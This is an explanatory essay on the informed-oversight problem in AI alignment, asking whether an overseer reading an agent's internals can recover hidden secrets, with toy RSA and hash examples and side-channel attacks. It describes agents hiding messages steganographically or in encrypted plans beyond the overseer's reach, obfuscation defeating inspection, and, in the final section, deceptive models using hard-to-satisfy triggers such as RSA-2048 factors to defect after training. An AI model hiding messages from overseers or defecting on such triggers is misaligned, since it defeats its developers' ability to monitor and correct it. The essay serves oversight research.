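# Can an overseer who sees an AI's internals recover the secrets behind its hashes, signatures and trapdoors?

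## The oversight problem and the cryptography it borrows

Informed oversight is a problem in AI alignment, the field that studies how to build AI systems that do what their developers intend. It concerns training by feedback, in which a judge scores an AI system's outputs and the training procedure adjusts the system to make high-scoring outputs more common. If the judge cannot tell bad outputs from good ones, both get the same score, and training cannot teach the system to favour the good ones.

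Even a very capable judge may face this problem. Since the 1970s cryptographers have designed functions that a computer can run forwards in an instant but that no known method can run backwards in a reasonable time. A system that uses one can produce an output with a property that nobody else can verify, however capable they are. If the system holds the secret behind that output somewhere in its workings while it computes, a judge who could read those workings might recover it. How far this is possible depends on what cryptographers have proved about getting secrets out of programs, and on what anyone can read out of a neural network.

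### The game

*Informed oversight* (ed. jessicat, 2016), an entry in the online reference work Arbital, describes the problem as a game between two players. An agent A, the AI system in training, produces an output y. An overseer B looks at y and gives it a score, B(y). B also has a utility function U, which measures how good an output really is by B's own standards, even when B can't work out its value. Training pushes A towards outputs with a high B(y), so B wants to choose scores that lead an agent pursuing them to do its best at U.

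The scores need not be perfect for this to work. B(y) has to be an *efficient* estimate of U(y) relative to A, roughly as economists use the term for markets. The score may be wrong, but nothing A knows lets it predict in which direction. A's expectation of U(y) − B(y) is therefore zero for every y it could output, so the output A expects to have the highest B(y) is also the one it expects to have the highest U(y).

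The error becomes a problem when A can predict it. Suppose B's scores are two points too high for outputs with some hidden flaw, and A can tell which outputs those are. A gains by including the flaw whenever it lowers real quality by less than two points. A doesn't have to reason about B for this to happen, since trial and error will lead A towards the flawed outputs because they score better.

The hope was that an overseer more capable than the agent would meet the condition more or less automatically. A chess grandmaster who marks a beginner's moves sees every threat the beginner saw and many more, so the beginner cannot know of a mistake in the marking. Some designs for safe AI rely on this hope, such as approval-directed agents, which take whichever action their overseer would rate highest. Arbital treats the oversight problem as a serious obstacle to these agents and to other approaches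 that use reinforcement learning (training on rewards).

The chess case is misleading because everything that bears on the move is on the board. In general, B is the better thinker, but only A carried out the computation that led to y, and A may have learned something along the way that B never works out. Arbital's first illustration is a Sudoku puzzle, which must have many valid solutions for the example to work. A solves the puzzle and outputs only part of its solution. B wants partial grids that can be extended to a complete solution. B can solve the puzzle too, probably faster, but most of the solutions B finds will disagree with A's fragment. That doesn't show the fragment is invalid, because it might belong to a solution B hasn't found.

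A second example is steganography, the practice of hiding a message inside innocent-looking material. B wants cat pictures with no hidden messages but cannot tell which pictures contain them. B therefore has to give all cat pictures the same score, so A has no reason to leave messages out.

*Using Machine Learning to Address AI Risk* (2017), a talk from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), makes the same point with an AI system that writes stories for a human to rate. Even a system less intelligent than the reader might plagiarise, and plagiarism can be easier to commit than to catch, because the reader may have to search far more texts than the writer copied from. The system might also be able to embed a secret message in polynomial time, while the reader needs exponential time to detect one. As the material gets longer, polynomial time grows at a manageable rate, but exponential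 time multiplies with each added step and soon exceeds the time available. MIRI took the name "informed oversight" from Paul Christiano, then a researcher at OpenAI.

Sudoku fragments and cat pictures are difficult to reason about precisely. The difficulty of finding a message in a photograph, for example, is hard to measure, and a clever enough B might find it. Cryptography offers cleaner cases, where the difficulty is defined and quantified.

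### Functions that run only one way

A *one-way function* is easy to compute but infeasible to invert on a typical output. The usual candidate is SHA-256, a widely used hash function that takes a message of practically any length and returns a string of 256 bits. For example, it maps "hello" to a string that begins 2cf24dba in hexadecimal. That string is the *image* of "hello", and "hello" is a *preimage* of it. Anyone who guesses "hello" can confirm the guess by hashing it, but nobody knows how to work back from the hash to the input without guessing. If the input had been a long random string, guessing would be hopeless.

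*New Directions in Cryptography* (Diffie and Hellman, 1976) calls a task "computationally infeasible" if it would take a finite but impossibly large amount of computation, and gives 10^100 instructions as an example. For hashes, *Hash Functions*, from the US standards agency NIST, puts the preimage resistance of SHA-256 at 256 bits, which means that finding any input that produces a randomly chosen hash value takes about 2^256 trials, or roughly 10^77. If the agent needed only a single hash to make the output, an overseer a billion times faster would still take about 10^68 times as long to find an input, so greater capability of the ordinary kind helps the overseer very little here.

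B might gain more from a different kind of superior capability, the ability to find a weakness in SHA-256 that human cryptographers have missed. Nobody has proved that one-way functions exist, and a proof would also settle the P versus NP question. Researchers did find an attack on an older hash function, SHA-1, which was part of the reason NIST deprecated it in 2011. That attack made it easier to find two inputs with the same hash, but NIST still lists SHA-1's resistance to inversion at its full 160 bits. The argument about oversight assumes that B has made no such breakthrough, which seems a fair working assumption.

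A *trapdoor* is extra information that makes an otherwise infeasible inversion easy. Diffie and Hellman had the idea of a trapdoor function but no example. Rivest, Shamir and Adleman supplied one, now known as RSA, two years later in their 1978 paper *A Method for Obtaining Digital Signatures and Public-Key Cryptosystems*.

Small numbers can show how the scheme works, though they offer no security. Alice picks two prime numbers, 3 and 11, and publishes their product, 33, together with an exponent, 3. To scramble the number 4, anyone can raise it to the power 3, which gives 64, and take the remainder on division by 33, which is 31. To unscramble 31, Alice raises it to the power 7, takes the remainder on division by 33, and gets 4 back. She used her primes to find the 7. It works because the product of the two exponents, 3 × 7 = 21, leaves a remainder of 1 on division by (3 − 1) × (11 − 1)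 = 20. Someone who knows only 33 and 3 has to factor 33 to find the 7, which takes a moment. Rivest and colleagues recommended primes of 100 digits each, which give a 200-digit product, and the scheme's security rests in part on how hard such a product is to factor.

*Public-key encryption* uses this procedure. Bob looks up Alice's published numbers, scrambles his message with them and sends her the result over an open line. Alice can read it but an eavesdropper cannot, even though Alice and Bob never met to agree on a key.

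A *digital signature* uses the same two exponents in the opposite order. Alice applies her private exponent to the message 4 and gets 16, since 4 to the power 7 leaves a remainder of 16 on division by 33. Anyone can raise 16 to the public power 3, take the remainder and recover the 4, but only the holder of the private exponent could have produced the 16. Diffie and Hellman had in mind a stockbroker who forges orders from clients to cover up unauthorised trades, and a client who disowns a real order after it loses money. A signature that others can check but not forge protects the client from the first fraud and the broker from the second.

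In the oversight game, the preimage, private key or trapdoor is always a *secret* that A may hold and that B lacks but could use to judge the output. For instance, if A's report contains a block of encrypted text, B can inspect every character and still not know whether it encrypts a shopping list or instructions to another AI system.

### Two strings that B cannot score

Arbital reduces the problem to two examples that use only a one-way function O, such as SHA-256. The notation 111x means three ones followed by the string x.

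In the first example, B wants strings of the form O(111x), so U gives a high value to any y that equals O(111x) for some x. A can easily produce such a string by choosing an x, putting 111 in front of it and hashing the result.

Arbital sets no limit on the length of x, but the example needs one with SHA-256, which has only 2^256 possible outputs. If x could be any length, practically every 256-bit string would be the hash of some input that begins with 111, and B could safely give full marks to all of them. So let x be 128 bits long. There are then at most 2^128 good strings, and a random 256-bit string has at most a 1 in 2^128 chance of being good.

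Now B receives y and has to score it. B can try values of x one after another, but even 2^80 hashes would cover only about one in 280 trillion of the candidates. B could instead look for a pattern in y, and one-wayness alone does not rule this out. If we add a zero to the end of every output of a one-way function, the new function is just as hard to invert, but B can immediately reject any string that ends in a one. The hash function in B's task therefore needs a slightly stronger property. Its outputs on random inputs must pass every efficient test for randomness. Cryptographers generally expect SHA-256 to behave this way, and they have proved that any one-way function can be used to construct a function that does.

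Given that property, no scoring rule B adopts can give good strings a noticeably higher average score than random ones. If one did, scoring would be an efficient test for telling the two apart, which the assumption rules out. So A gets nearly the same average score whether it does what B wants or outputs noise.

In the second example, B instead wants strings that are *not* equal to O(111x) for any short x. The intended strategy for A is to produce a uniformly random string, which will almost certainly qualify. But A could also pick a random x and output O(111x), and B would be unable to tell the difference. By the same reasoning about averages, if B penalises a string on suspicion, it penalises honest random strings equally often. As in the cat picture example, the output can carry a covert mark, because anyone who holds x can later recognise a string that otherwise passes for random.

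B cannot judge either example from y alone, but the two differ once A can send more. In the first, B can announce that it will reward A only for strings that come with their x. A has the x and every reason to reveal it, and B can check it with one hash. In the second, an honest A has nothing to attach, because proving that no x exists would ordinarily require searching all 2^128 candidates. The proof that a string is bad is x itself, but only a dishonest A has it, and would be foolish to reveal it. A commenter on the Arbital entry draws this contrast and suggests that the real difficulty is eliciting the negative arguments. The commenter adds that realistic cases will have plenty of arguments on both sides.

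One could patch the second example by making A generate its string in a provably random way, such as from published lottery results. Arbital describes a patch of this kind as unlikely to generalise to problems much different from this one. It is hard to see an equivalent for a story, let alone a plan to cure a disease.

### What the overseer can see

So far B has had *black-box access* to A, meaning that it sees only A's inputs and outputs, though it may be able to choose the inputs and try as many as it likes. With *white-box access*, B also sees A's code, its weights (the numbers adjusted in training that determine how the network behaves) and its *activations* (the intermediate numbers the network computes between input and output).

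Cryptographers' security claims about hashes and ciphers mostly concern an outside attacker. Diffie and Hellman assumed an opponent who knows everything about the system except the key. In the strongest of the three attacks they defined on a cipher, the opponent can also submit unlimited messages of its own choosing and study the encrypted results, but it cannot see the machine's memory while the machine uses the key. When NIST describes its approved hash algorithms as secure, it means that nobody can feasibly find a message from its digest (the hash), but this does not protect a message that is still in memory.

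MIRI's talk raises a different possibility, training the agent to output a report alongside its action to help the overseer evaluate it. An audience question at the talk suggested that the report may be open to the same doubts as the story. If A hides a message in a picture, it can also leave the message out of its report. Direct inspection does not depend on A's candour in this way.

Arbital lists inspection as an attempted solution. If B could see A's thought processes as well as y, it could use all the information A has, and its score would once again be an efficient estimate of U(y) from A's point of view. According to the entry, the one drawback is that B would have to understand something about A's mental architecture, so a solution that assumes less would be preferable. For the string O(111x), x is only 128 bits long, and B could confirm it with a single hash. But B would first have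 to find those bits among the numbers inside a neural network, in a form it could recognise. Does seeing the internals give B back its advantage?

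## The argument that the secret must be in the activations

The case for inspection starts from the observation that A cannot hash an x it does not have. If A made O(111x) by choosing x and hashing it, then x passed through A's workings, and an overseer's recording of those workings contains x somewhere. The full argument has five premises. The *inspector* is the overseer, or a tool the overseer uses, when examining the agent's internals.

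1. The agent produced y by a computation that used the secret.
2. So the secret, or an equivalent of it, was in the agent's state at some moment.
3. The inspector sees every state.
4. The inspector can recover the secret from those states at feasible cost.
5. With the secret, the overseer can score y correctly.

For the string O(111x), the first premise is nearly trivial, because an agent that did not start from an x could only have found a good string by luck. The one exception is that A may have copied the string from its input, in which case whoever made the string had x and A never did. The second premise adds very little to the first, since a program cannot use a number without having either the number or something else that works in its place.

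The third premise only stipulates what access the inspector has, and "sees" means only that the inspector has the activations on file. A developer who runs the agent on its own computers can log every activation, or can save the weights, the inputs and any random choices and recompute the activations later, though this may be expensive.

The argument depends mostly on premise 4, and a rough calculation shows why. Suppose the log of one computation is a trillion bits long and contains x as 128 consecutive bits. There are about a trillion places where x could start. For each one, the inspector can take the 128 bits, put 111 in front of them, hash the result and compare it with y. This takes about 2^40 hashes, a modest job for a modern computer, and the inspector doesn't need to understand anything about the agent. But suppose the same 128 bits are scattered through the log in an unknown order.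 There are then roughly 2^5120 ways to pick them out, so the inspector would do better to ignore the log and guess x directly. Both cases assume that each bit of x appears in the log as a bit, but A might instead hold x as a pattern spread over thousands of activations.

The difficulty of recovering the secret therefore depends on how much the inspector knows about how A stores and handles information. Arbital treats the need for this knowledge as a drawback of inspection, but it looks more like the main problem, because without it the inspector has the secret somewhere in the recorded data and no practical way to find it.

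Premise 5 is easy to satisfy for the hash examples once B has x. When B wants strings that are *not* of the form O(111x), B also has to interpret a search that finds nothing. If the inspector would find any x that existed, an empty search shows that the string is acceptable. If it would find only half of them, A can cheat undetected half the time. Inspection would still partly answer the commenter on Arbital who asked how to elicit the arguments against an output, because the inspector can take x without A's cooperation. The premise is a stronger assumption for richer outputs. For instance, the secret might be a key to an encrypted plan, and B would still have to judge the plan.

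### When a list of queries is enough

In 2016, Paul Christiano described a setting in which the whole argument holds. He replaced the hash function with an *oracle*, an imaginary device that answers each new query with a random string and gives the same answer if the query is repeated. Nobody can work out an answer without submitting the query.

In this model the agent cheats by outputting O(zxx), the oracle's answer to a string z followed by two copies of a string x. Given only y, B can do no more than it could with O(111x).

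Suppose B gets the list of queries that A made. The query zxx is almost certain to be on it, because without submitting zxx, A could only have guessed the 256-bit answer, with a 1 in 2^256 chance of being right. B resubmits the queries to the oracle until one returns y, and the doubled x in that query exposes the cheat. This check takes B at most as many queries as A made.

Recovery takes little computation because the list separates A's queries from everything else A did. Christiano cautions that the "queries" in a real computation are not labeled. SHA-256, for example, is a long series of additions, shifts and logical operations on 32-bit numbers. If A runs ordinary software that calls a standard hashing routine, a programmer can get the list by logging every call. If A is a neural network that has learned to compute the hash itself, those operations are mixed in with all its other arithmetic.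 Someone then has to decide which parts of the arithmetic amount to an evaluation of O, and on what input, even though zxx may never appear in one piece.

Christiano also gave a counterexample in which the caveat defeats the argument. Suppose A is a cryptographically obfuscated program, rewritten to behave exactly as before but with unintelligible code. The program still uses the secret, and B can still log every state it passes through. But the log may help B no more than the outputs alone would, in which case premise 4 fails while the first three hold. Any method that worked on every possible agent would have to work on this program too. Cryptographers have theorems on when such programs exist, and the details matter.

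Christiano therefore limited his hope to what he called an "understandable model class", a class of models whose workings the overseer can follow. If training chose A from such a class, the obfuscated program would not be among the candidates. It is an open question whether any such class is rich enough to contain very capable agents.

He later stated the requirement on the overseer more generally in his post *Towards formalizing universality*, which defines *ascription universality*. Roughly, a question-answering system has this property if it is better informed than any particular simpler computation, as the chess grandmaster is better informed than the beginner. An obfuscated program with a key inside it is a much harder case, since it could be tiny compared with the overseer and still contain something the overseer doesn't know.

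*A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* describes a related aim of the Alignment Research Center (ARC), which Christiano founded. A developer would use a network's weights to estimate a quantity such as the probability of catastrophic failure, then train the network to lower that estimate, without having to wait for a failure to turn up in testing. This demands less than premise 4 in one respect, because someone could in principle estimate how often a network fails without identifying the input that makes it fail. But if the failure depends on a well-hidden secret, an estimator that misses the secret may also get the probability wrong.

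### Reading a private exponent off the arithmetic

A small RSA signature is a case where the argument succeeds. The agent's secret primes are 61 and 53, and the public key consists of their product, N = 3233, and the exponent 17. The private exponent is 413, which works because 17 × 413 = 7021 leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 780, the smallest number divisible by both 61 − 1 and 53 − 1. (The earlier example with Alice used the product of 61 − 1 and 53 − 1 instead of 780, which also works but can give a larger exponent.) The numbers in both examples are far too small to be secure.

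The agent signs the message 2790 and outputs 65. B can check the signature with the public key, since 65^17 leaves a remainder of 2790 when divided by 3233. The secret is the private exponent, which B lacks.

To sign, the agent has to raise 2790 to the power 413 and take the remainder on division by 3233. A standard shortcut is *square-and-multiply*, which is needed because real exponents are hundreds of digits long and multiplying by 2790 over and over would never finish. In binary, 413 is 110011101. The agent starts with 1 and reads these digits from left to right. At every digit it squares its current number, and if the digit is 1 it also multiplies by 2790. It keeps only the remainder after each operation. Squaring doubles the exponent and multiplying by 2790 adds one to it, so the exponent reaches 413 at the last digit.

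| Binary digit | After squaring | After multiplying by 2790 | Power of 2790 reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2790 | 1 |
| 1 | 2269 | 296 | 3 |
| 0 | 325 | – | 6 |
| 0 | 2169 | – | 12 |
| 1 | 546 | 597 | 25 |
| 1 | 779 | 834 | 51 |
| 1 | 461 | 2689 | 103 |
| 0 | 1733 | – | 206 |
| 1 | 3065 | 65 | 413 |

Suppose the inspector sees only the working values in order (1, 1, 2790, 2269, 296, 325, 2169 and so on), without the first or last column. It can identify each step by trying both operations. For instance, squaring 296 gives 87,616, which leaves a remainder of 325, the next value in the list, so the agent squared. Squaring 325 and taking the remainder gives the following value, 2169, so the agent squared again without multiplying in between, which means the digit it had just processed was a 0.

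Continuing this way, the inspector finds nine squarings and six multiplications. A squaring followed by a multiplication stands for a 1, and a squaring alone stands for a 0. The sequence is 1, 1, 0, 0, 1, 1, 1, 0, 1, which is 413 in binary. To check this, the inspector can encrypt a new number, 2, with the public key, which gives 1752, and then raise 1752 to the power 413, which gives 2 again. All five premises hold, and recovering the key took barely more work than computing the signature.

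People have stolen real keys in this way with much less access than an inspector would have. Kocher, Jaffe and colleagues (2011), in *Introduction to differential power analysis*, recorded a device's power use during an RSA decryption. Multiplications used more power than squarings, so a 1 in the key showed up as a short bump followed by a taller one, and a 0 as a short bump alone. They could read the key directly from the graph.

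*Flush+Reload* (Yarom and Falkner, 2013) describes a spy program that recovers most of a secret key from GnuPG, a free encryption program running on the same computer. Programs that use the same code can share one copy of it in memory, and the processor keeps recently used pieces in a fast store called a cache. The spy program clears a piece of GnuPG's code from the cache, waits briefly, then loads it again and times the load. A fast load means that GnuPG has used that piece in the meantime. By timing the right pieces, the spy program can follow the order of squarings and multiplications without reading any of the numbers GnuPG is working with. From a single signature or decryption, it recovered 98.7% of the key bits on average, and 96.7% when the two programs ran in separate virtual machines. These were laboratory tests on otherwise idle machines.

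Programmers can block attacks of this kind by making the agent do one squaring and one multiplication for every digit, whatever its value. One such method, Montgomery's ladder, keeps two working numbers and uses the digit only to decide which of them to square. Someone watching from outside can then no longer work out the key from the order of operations. But an inspector who can see the working numbers can still check which one the agent squared, and so read off the digits.

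The version of GnuPG that Yarom and Falkner attacked also shows why premise 2 needs the words "or an equivalent". To save time, it used two smaller exponents, one for each prime, instead of the whole private exponent. In the toy key these would be 53 and 49, the remainders when 413 is divided by 60 and by 52. An inspector who searched the computation for 413 would not find it, but either of the smaller exponents is enough to break the key. For example, an inspector who has 53 can raise 2 to the power 17 × 53 = 901 and take the remainder on division by 3233, which is 1222. Subtracting 2 leaves 1220, and the largest number that divides both 1220 and 3233 is 61, one of the secret primes. The agent might also hold 2753, a different exponent that produces exactly the same signatures as 413. An inspector therefore has to look for anything that could be used in place of the secret, and for RSA the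 mathematics of what could be used is well understood.

### What the example assumed

The toy signature was an easy case because the inspector could see the agent's steps, could read the numbers, and knew the algorithm.

The agent performed its steps one at a time and in order. If it had merged several squarings into one operation, the inspector would have had fewer values to compare. The attack on GnuPG suggests that an inspector can tolerate some missing information, since the spy program missed some of the bits and saw no working values.

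The numbers were also in plain notation, so that 296 meant 296. Kocher and colleagues show that plain notation is not always necessary either. They attacked a smart card running AES-128, a standard cipher with a 16-byte key. Early in the cipher, the card combines each byte of the key with one byte of the message and looks up the result in a published table. They recorded the card's power use 4,000 times, with the same key and a different known message each time. For each of the 256 possible values of a key byte, they calculated one bit of the table's output for every recording, sorted the recordings into two piles by that bit, and compared the average power use. The right value gave clearly different averages at the moments when the card was handling the bit, while wrong values gave much smaller differences or none.

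The difference was small. At one such moment the average reading was 116.9 units when the bit was 1 and 121.9 when it was 0, while individual readings typically varied by about 10 units. Thousands of recordings together could therefore reveal the bit, although a single one could not. The method also let the researchers find the key one byte at a time, with 16 × 256 = 4,096 guesses instead of 2^128. Kocher and colleagues find it unsurprising that keys are so easy to recover once an attacker has information about "computational intermediates that the cipher designer assumed would be hidden". But their statistical method needs many runs with the same secret, and an agent that picks a new x for every string gives the inspector only one run for each x.

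The inspector also knew the algorithm, and this assumption is much harder to drop. It knew that the agent was computing remainders on division by 3233, using square-and-multiply and reading the digits from the left. Without that knowledge, the inspector could not have interpreted the numbers 2269, 296, 325. The real attacks also required knowledge of the algorithm. Yarom and Falkner had to know which pieces of GnuPG's code to watch, and the attack on the smart card would have failed if the researchers had not known which table the card was using.

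An inspector can sometimes work out the algorithm from the recording. Kocher and colleagues point to the power graph of a device running a cipher called triple DES, in which a pattern repeats 16 times, once for each round of DES. An analyst who had not been told the cipher could use that pattern to help identify it, because DES is a published standard and the analyst could compare the graph with a short list of well-known designs. But a neural network that learned to sign or hash through training may use a method that matches no known design, and the inspector would then have to work out the method before looking for the key.

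## Which computations require the agent to hold a secret

The first two premises of the argument were easy to accept for the toy signer because it worked from the private exponent 413. They are harder to accept for some other operations. For example, an agent can encrypt a message without holding a key that decrypts it. The table covers six common operations. The last, *homomorphic encryption*, is a way of calculating with encrypted data without decrypting it.

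| Operation | What the agent must hold | When it holds it | What an inspector could find |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hashing a message it chose | The message | From choosing the message until it finishes the hash | The message |
| Signing | The private key or an equivalent | During every signature, and usually in storage between them | The key in some form |
| Decrypting | The private key or an equivalent | During every decryption, and usually in storage between them | The key in some form, and the decrypted message |
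| Verifying a signature | The message, the signature and the public key | During the check | Nothing secret |
| Encrypting with someone else's public key | The message, the public key and any random numbers the scheme uses | Until it finishes encrypting | The message, but no private key |
| Computing on data encrypted under someone else's key | The encrypted data and usually some public key material | During the computation | The operations the agent performed, but neither the data nor the private key |

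The last column assumes that the inspector records the agent throughout the period in the third column and can interpret the recording.

### What the public key is enough for

An agent needs only the public numbers 3233 and 17 to check whether 65 is a valid signature on 2790. Even an overseer who understood every activation would not find the private exponent, because only the signer has it. The overseer doesn't need the exponent to run the same check itself.

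Encrypting with a public key doesn't require the private key either, but the agent does hold the message, which the overseer lacks. If the agent encrypts the number 2 with the toy public key, it outputs 1752. An overseer who finds the 2 in the recording can check it by encrypting it again and getting 1752. Practical schemes mix fresh random numbers into each encryption, because otherwise anyone could test guesses at the message this way. The overseer then needs those random numbers too, but they also pass through the agent's state.

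To recover a message from the agent that encrypted it, an overseer has to record the agent's internals before it deletes the message and the random numbers used in the encryption. After that, neither the agent nor the overseer can read the encrypted message without the decryption key. But an agent that needs to continue decrypting messages has to keep the key or an equivalent, so an overseer who arrives a month late can still find it and use it to read every message encrypted under that key.

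The entry for signing has an exception, because an agent can produce some valid signatures without the key. With the bare form of RSA in the toy example, it could raise 65 to the public power 17, get 2790, and present 65 as its signature on 2790. But the agent cannot choose what it signs this way, because the message is whatever number comes out. Real signature schemes also hash the message before signing, so a forger would have to find a message with a particular hash. When somebody else picks the message, cryptographers assume that signing is infeasible without the key or an equivalent. Like one-wayness, this assumption has not been proved.

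### Working on data that stays encrypted

Bare RSA also gives a small example of homomorphic encryption. Suppose someone encrypts 2 and 3 with the toy public key and gives the agent the results, 1752 and 1211. The agent multiplies them, divides by 3233 and keeps the remainder, 824. This is the encryption of 6, because 2^17 × 3^17 = 6^17. The key's owner can decrypt 824 to get 6, but the agent has handled only encrypted values.

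With numbers this small, an inspector could encrypt everything from 0 to 3232 and compare the results with the encrypted values, but this would not work with realistic sizes and randomness added to the encryption. RSA supports multiplying encrypted numbers but not adding them. Fully homomorphic schemes support both, which is enough to run any program of limited length on encrypted data, though much more slowly than on ordinary data.

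In this case the first premise fails even though the secret exists, because the secret is on another computer. *Extractable Functions*, a set of lecture slides by Bitansky, Canetti and colleagues, makes the general point that knowing an encryption of x isn't like knowing x. The inspector can still see that the agent multiplied two hidden numbers. But if the encrypted data include a program as well as its inputs, the agent only has to run a general-purpose interpreter over them, and the inspector sees the same sequence of operations whatever the hidden program does.

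An agent could therefore output an encrypted plan that neither it nor the overseer can read. Better tools for reading activations wouldn't help. The overseer would probably do better to give no credit for output encrypted under a key the overseer cannot obtain. It would lose little by doing this unless the agent's honest work involves other people's encrypted data.

### One key in many forms

For the operations that do need a private key, the inspector has to know what counts as one. With the toy key, an agent that signs the way GnuPG did stores the primes 61 and 53 and the smaller exponents 53 and 49. (The number 53 turns up twice only by coincidence.)

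To sign 2790, the agent first divides it by 61 and keeps the remainder, 45. It raises 45 to the power 53 and divides the result by 61, which leaves 4. It then does the same with the other prime, 53. Dividing 2790 by 53 leaves 34, and dividing 34 to the power 49 by 53 leaves 12. The agent then finds the one number below 3233 that leaves 4 when divided by 61 and 12 when divided by 53. That number is 65, the same signature as before, and 413 does not appear in any step.

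The check that worked on the earlier recording fails on the new one. It tested whether each value was the remainder when the square of the previous value is divided by 3233. In the new recording the agent squares 45 and gets 12, but 45 squared is 2025, which is already below 3233, so the remainder should be 2025. An inspector who suspects that the agent is dividing by a secret prime factor of 3233 instead can recover that prime, which is the key, from this one pair of values. If 12 is the remainder when 2025 is divided by the prime, then 2025 − 12 = 2013 must be a multiple of it. The largest number that divides both 2013 and 3233 is 61, so the prime is 61.

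Once the inspector has a factor of an RSA public number, they can compute the other forms of the private key almost at once. In a blog post about cracking a weak RSA message, Menghrajani factors a 20-digit public number, computes the private exponent and both smaller exponents with one line of code each, and decrypts the message with the rebuilt key.

The inspector can't search for every private exponent that works, because adding 780 to one in the toy key always gives another (413, 1193, 1973, 2753 and so on). The inspector should instead test whether each candidate works, for example by trying to decrypt something with it.

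Even this test can miss a key that the agent holds in parts. Suppose the key is 413, but the agent stores 200 and 213, raises 2790 to each power separately, and multiplies the results. The product is 2790 to the power 413, yet the agent never adds the two exponents, and neither decrypts anything alone. An inspector who doesn't know about the split would have to try pairs. If the agent's memory contains a million candidate numbers, there are about half a trillion pairs, which is a large but feasible search. Splitting the key into ten parts would make a blind search infeasible.

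If "an equivalent" of the key means anything that can produce signatures, it includes the whole agent, since anyone with a copy of an agent that can sign can run it to sign messages. Premise 2 is then true by definition, but it no longer implies that the agent contains a short number for the inspector to find. Even for RSA, nobody has proved that a program able to sign any message must contain something that reveals the factors.

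An overseer with a copy of the agent doesn't always need to isolate the agent's key. For example, to read an encrypted message that somebody sent to the agent, the overseer can run the copy on that message and read the decrypted text from the activations, provided it can recognise the text there.

### Outputs with no secret behind them

An agent can also output a hash or a ciphertext without having the secret when the inspector looks. This can happen in four ways: the agent copied the value, it sampled the value without choosing a preimage, it used the secret earlier and discarded it, or the training process computed the value and stored it in the weights.

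An agent can output f(x), where f is a one-way function, without holding x. The simplest way is to copy f(x) from its input. *Towards a Theory of Extractable Functions* (Canetti and Dakdouk, 2009) considers a program that receives f(x) for a random x and outputs it. No efficient procedure can recover x from this program, because the program contains only f(x), and recovering x from f(x) would mean inverting f.

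An inspector who looks for the agent's output, y = f(x), among its inputs may miss this case, because the input can encode y in a form that is hard to see. Canetti and Dakdouk describe an input that contains two strings of bits for each bit of y. The program counts the positions where both strings have a 1. An even count stands for 0 and an odd count for 1. For instance, 1011 and 1101 both have a 1 in the first and last positions, so the count is two and the bit is 0. The program can easily work out y this way, but x stays as hard to find as ever. An inspector who missed the encoding might conclude that the agent had made y itself, and keep searching for an x that the agent never had.

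When an agent is *sampling*, no computer may ever have held the secret. A one-way permutation is a one-way function that rearranges a set of strings, so that every string in the set is the image of exactly one string in the set. Canetti and Dakdouk point out that an agent can easily output a valid image of such a function without knowing a preimage, since any random string in the set will do. The toy public key also rearranges a set: raising a number to the power 17 and taking the remainder on division by 3233 rearranges the numbers from 0 to 3232. If the agent picks 1000 at random, it has picked the encryption of some number without knowing which.

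This doesn't work for the strings O(111x) in Arbital's examples, which are so rare that a random 256-bit string is practically never one of them. But rarity alone does not prevent sampling. For example, if a function applies a one-way permutation to a 128-bit string and then appends 128 zeros, its images are just as rare among 256-bit strings, but an agent can produce one by writing 128 random bits followed by the zeros. For certain other functions, cryptographers do assume that nobody can produce an image without having a preimage.

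In Arbital's second example, the overseer wants strings that are *not* of the form O(111x). A search for x finds nothing whether the agent honestly sampled its string or cheated by copying O(111x) from somewhere else. To tell these cases apart, the overseer has to trace the string to its origin and check that it came from a source of random numbers and not from a message that somebody slipped into the input.

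The agent may also have discarded the secret. In a long task, an agent might hash a message, save the hash to a file, overwrite the message, and report the hash an hour later. A recording of the last step would show only the agent reading a file, but a recording of the whole task would contain the message. Recording only the last step therefore violates premise 3, which requires the inspector to see every state.

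Sometimes the inspector can recover a discarded secret by computing it again. Bitansky and colleagues describe an agent that stores a short key s. When the agent receives a number k, which selects a function from a family, it combines s and k into a random-looking x and outputs the image of x under that function. The agent's state doesn't contain x before k arrives, and the agent can delete x after using it. But an inspector who has s, k and the rule for combining them can compute x at any time, so storing s is equivalent to storing every x the agent will ever use.

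Finally, the agent may have had the image *stored* in its weights since training. The network might have memorised a list of hashes in the training text, or an earlier version of it might have computed the hash from a message that the finished version no longer contains. The developer can log every activation from the first day of use and still not have x, because x was last present before that day. The place to look for x is the training record, the sequence of data and weight updates that produced the agent. Evan Hubinger's *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment* suggests that access to the model's history would help an overseer with the related problem of an agent that models the overseer's judgements.

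Arbital's condition fails only if the agent can predict the overseer's errors, and an agent that copies a string without knowing anything about it cannot predict them. But an agent can know a fact about a string without having the secret that would prove it. Suppose the training text stated that a certain string was the hash of a message x beginning with 111. The agent then has reason to expect a high true value for that string. An inspector might be able to read this belief in the agent's activations, but without x the overseer cannot confirm it by hashing x, and would have to decide how far to trust the training text.

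### Recognising a solution without having one

Factoring gives a simple example of knowing a fact without knowing its proof. Bitansky and colleagues distinguish knowing that a number is not prime from knowing one of its factors. By Fermat's theorem, if an odd number N is prime, then 2^(N − 1) leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by N. For N = 3233, the remainder is 1581, so 3233 is not prime. This calculation doesn't use the factors of 3233, which are 61 and 53, and it stays quick even for numbers with hundreds of digits that nobody can factor.

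Checking factors that somebody else supplies is even easier, because it takes one multiplication. An agent can therefore react to a solution it could not have found. Paul Christiano built an example on this, which a commenter quotes under *some thoughts about deceptive mesaoptimization*, a forum post about AI systems that hide their aims during training. The example involves *adversarial training*, in which a second system, the adversary, searches for inputs that make the model behave badly, and the developer penalises the model for each one.

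Christiano's model picks a puzzle, such as factoring RSA-2048, a 617-digit number from a public factoring challenge, and behaves badly only when it sees a solution. An adversary may understand all of this and still be unable to find an input that triggers the bad behaviour, because it would have to factor the number first. If somebody publishes the factors years later, the model may well come across them and behave badly.

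Hubinger, who credits the example to Christiano, calls this "conditional defection". A deceptive model that behaves well only during training could treat the factors as a sign that training has ended. Any condition that is easier to check than to satisfy would also work. RSA-2048 is known not to be prime, so its factors certainly exist, but Hubinger adds that the model could use a condition that nobody knows to be satisfiable. A commenter on the forum post gives the example of a model that waits for an input whose SHA-512 hash is all zeros. Such an input very probably exists, but this is unproven, so even an inspector who understands the test perfectly cannot be sure that anything would pass it.

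The first two premises fail for all these models, because a model can compare a product with RSA-2048 without containing either factor. The inspector can still find the test. In a toy version, this would be a step that multiplies two numbers from the input and switches to different behaviour if the product is 3233.

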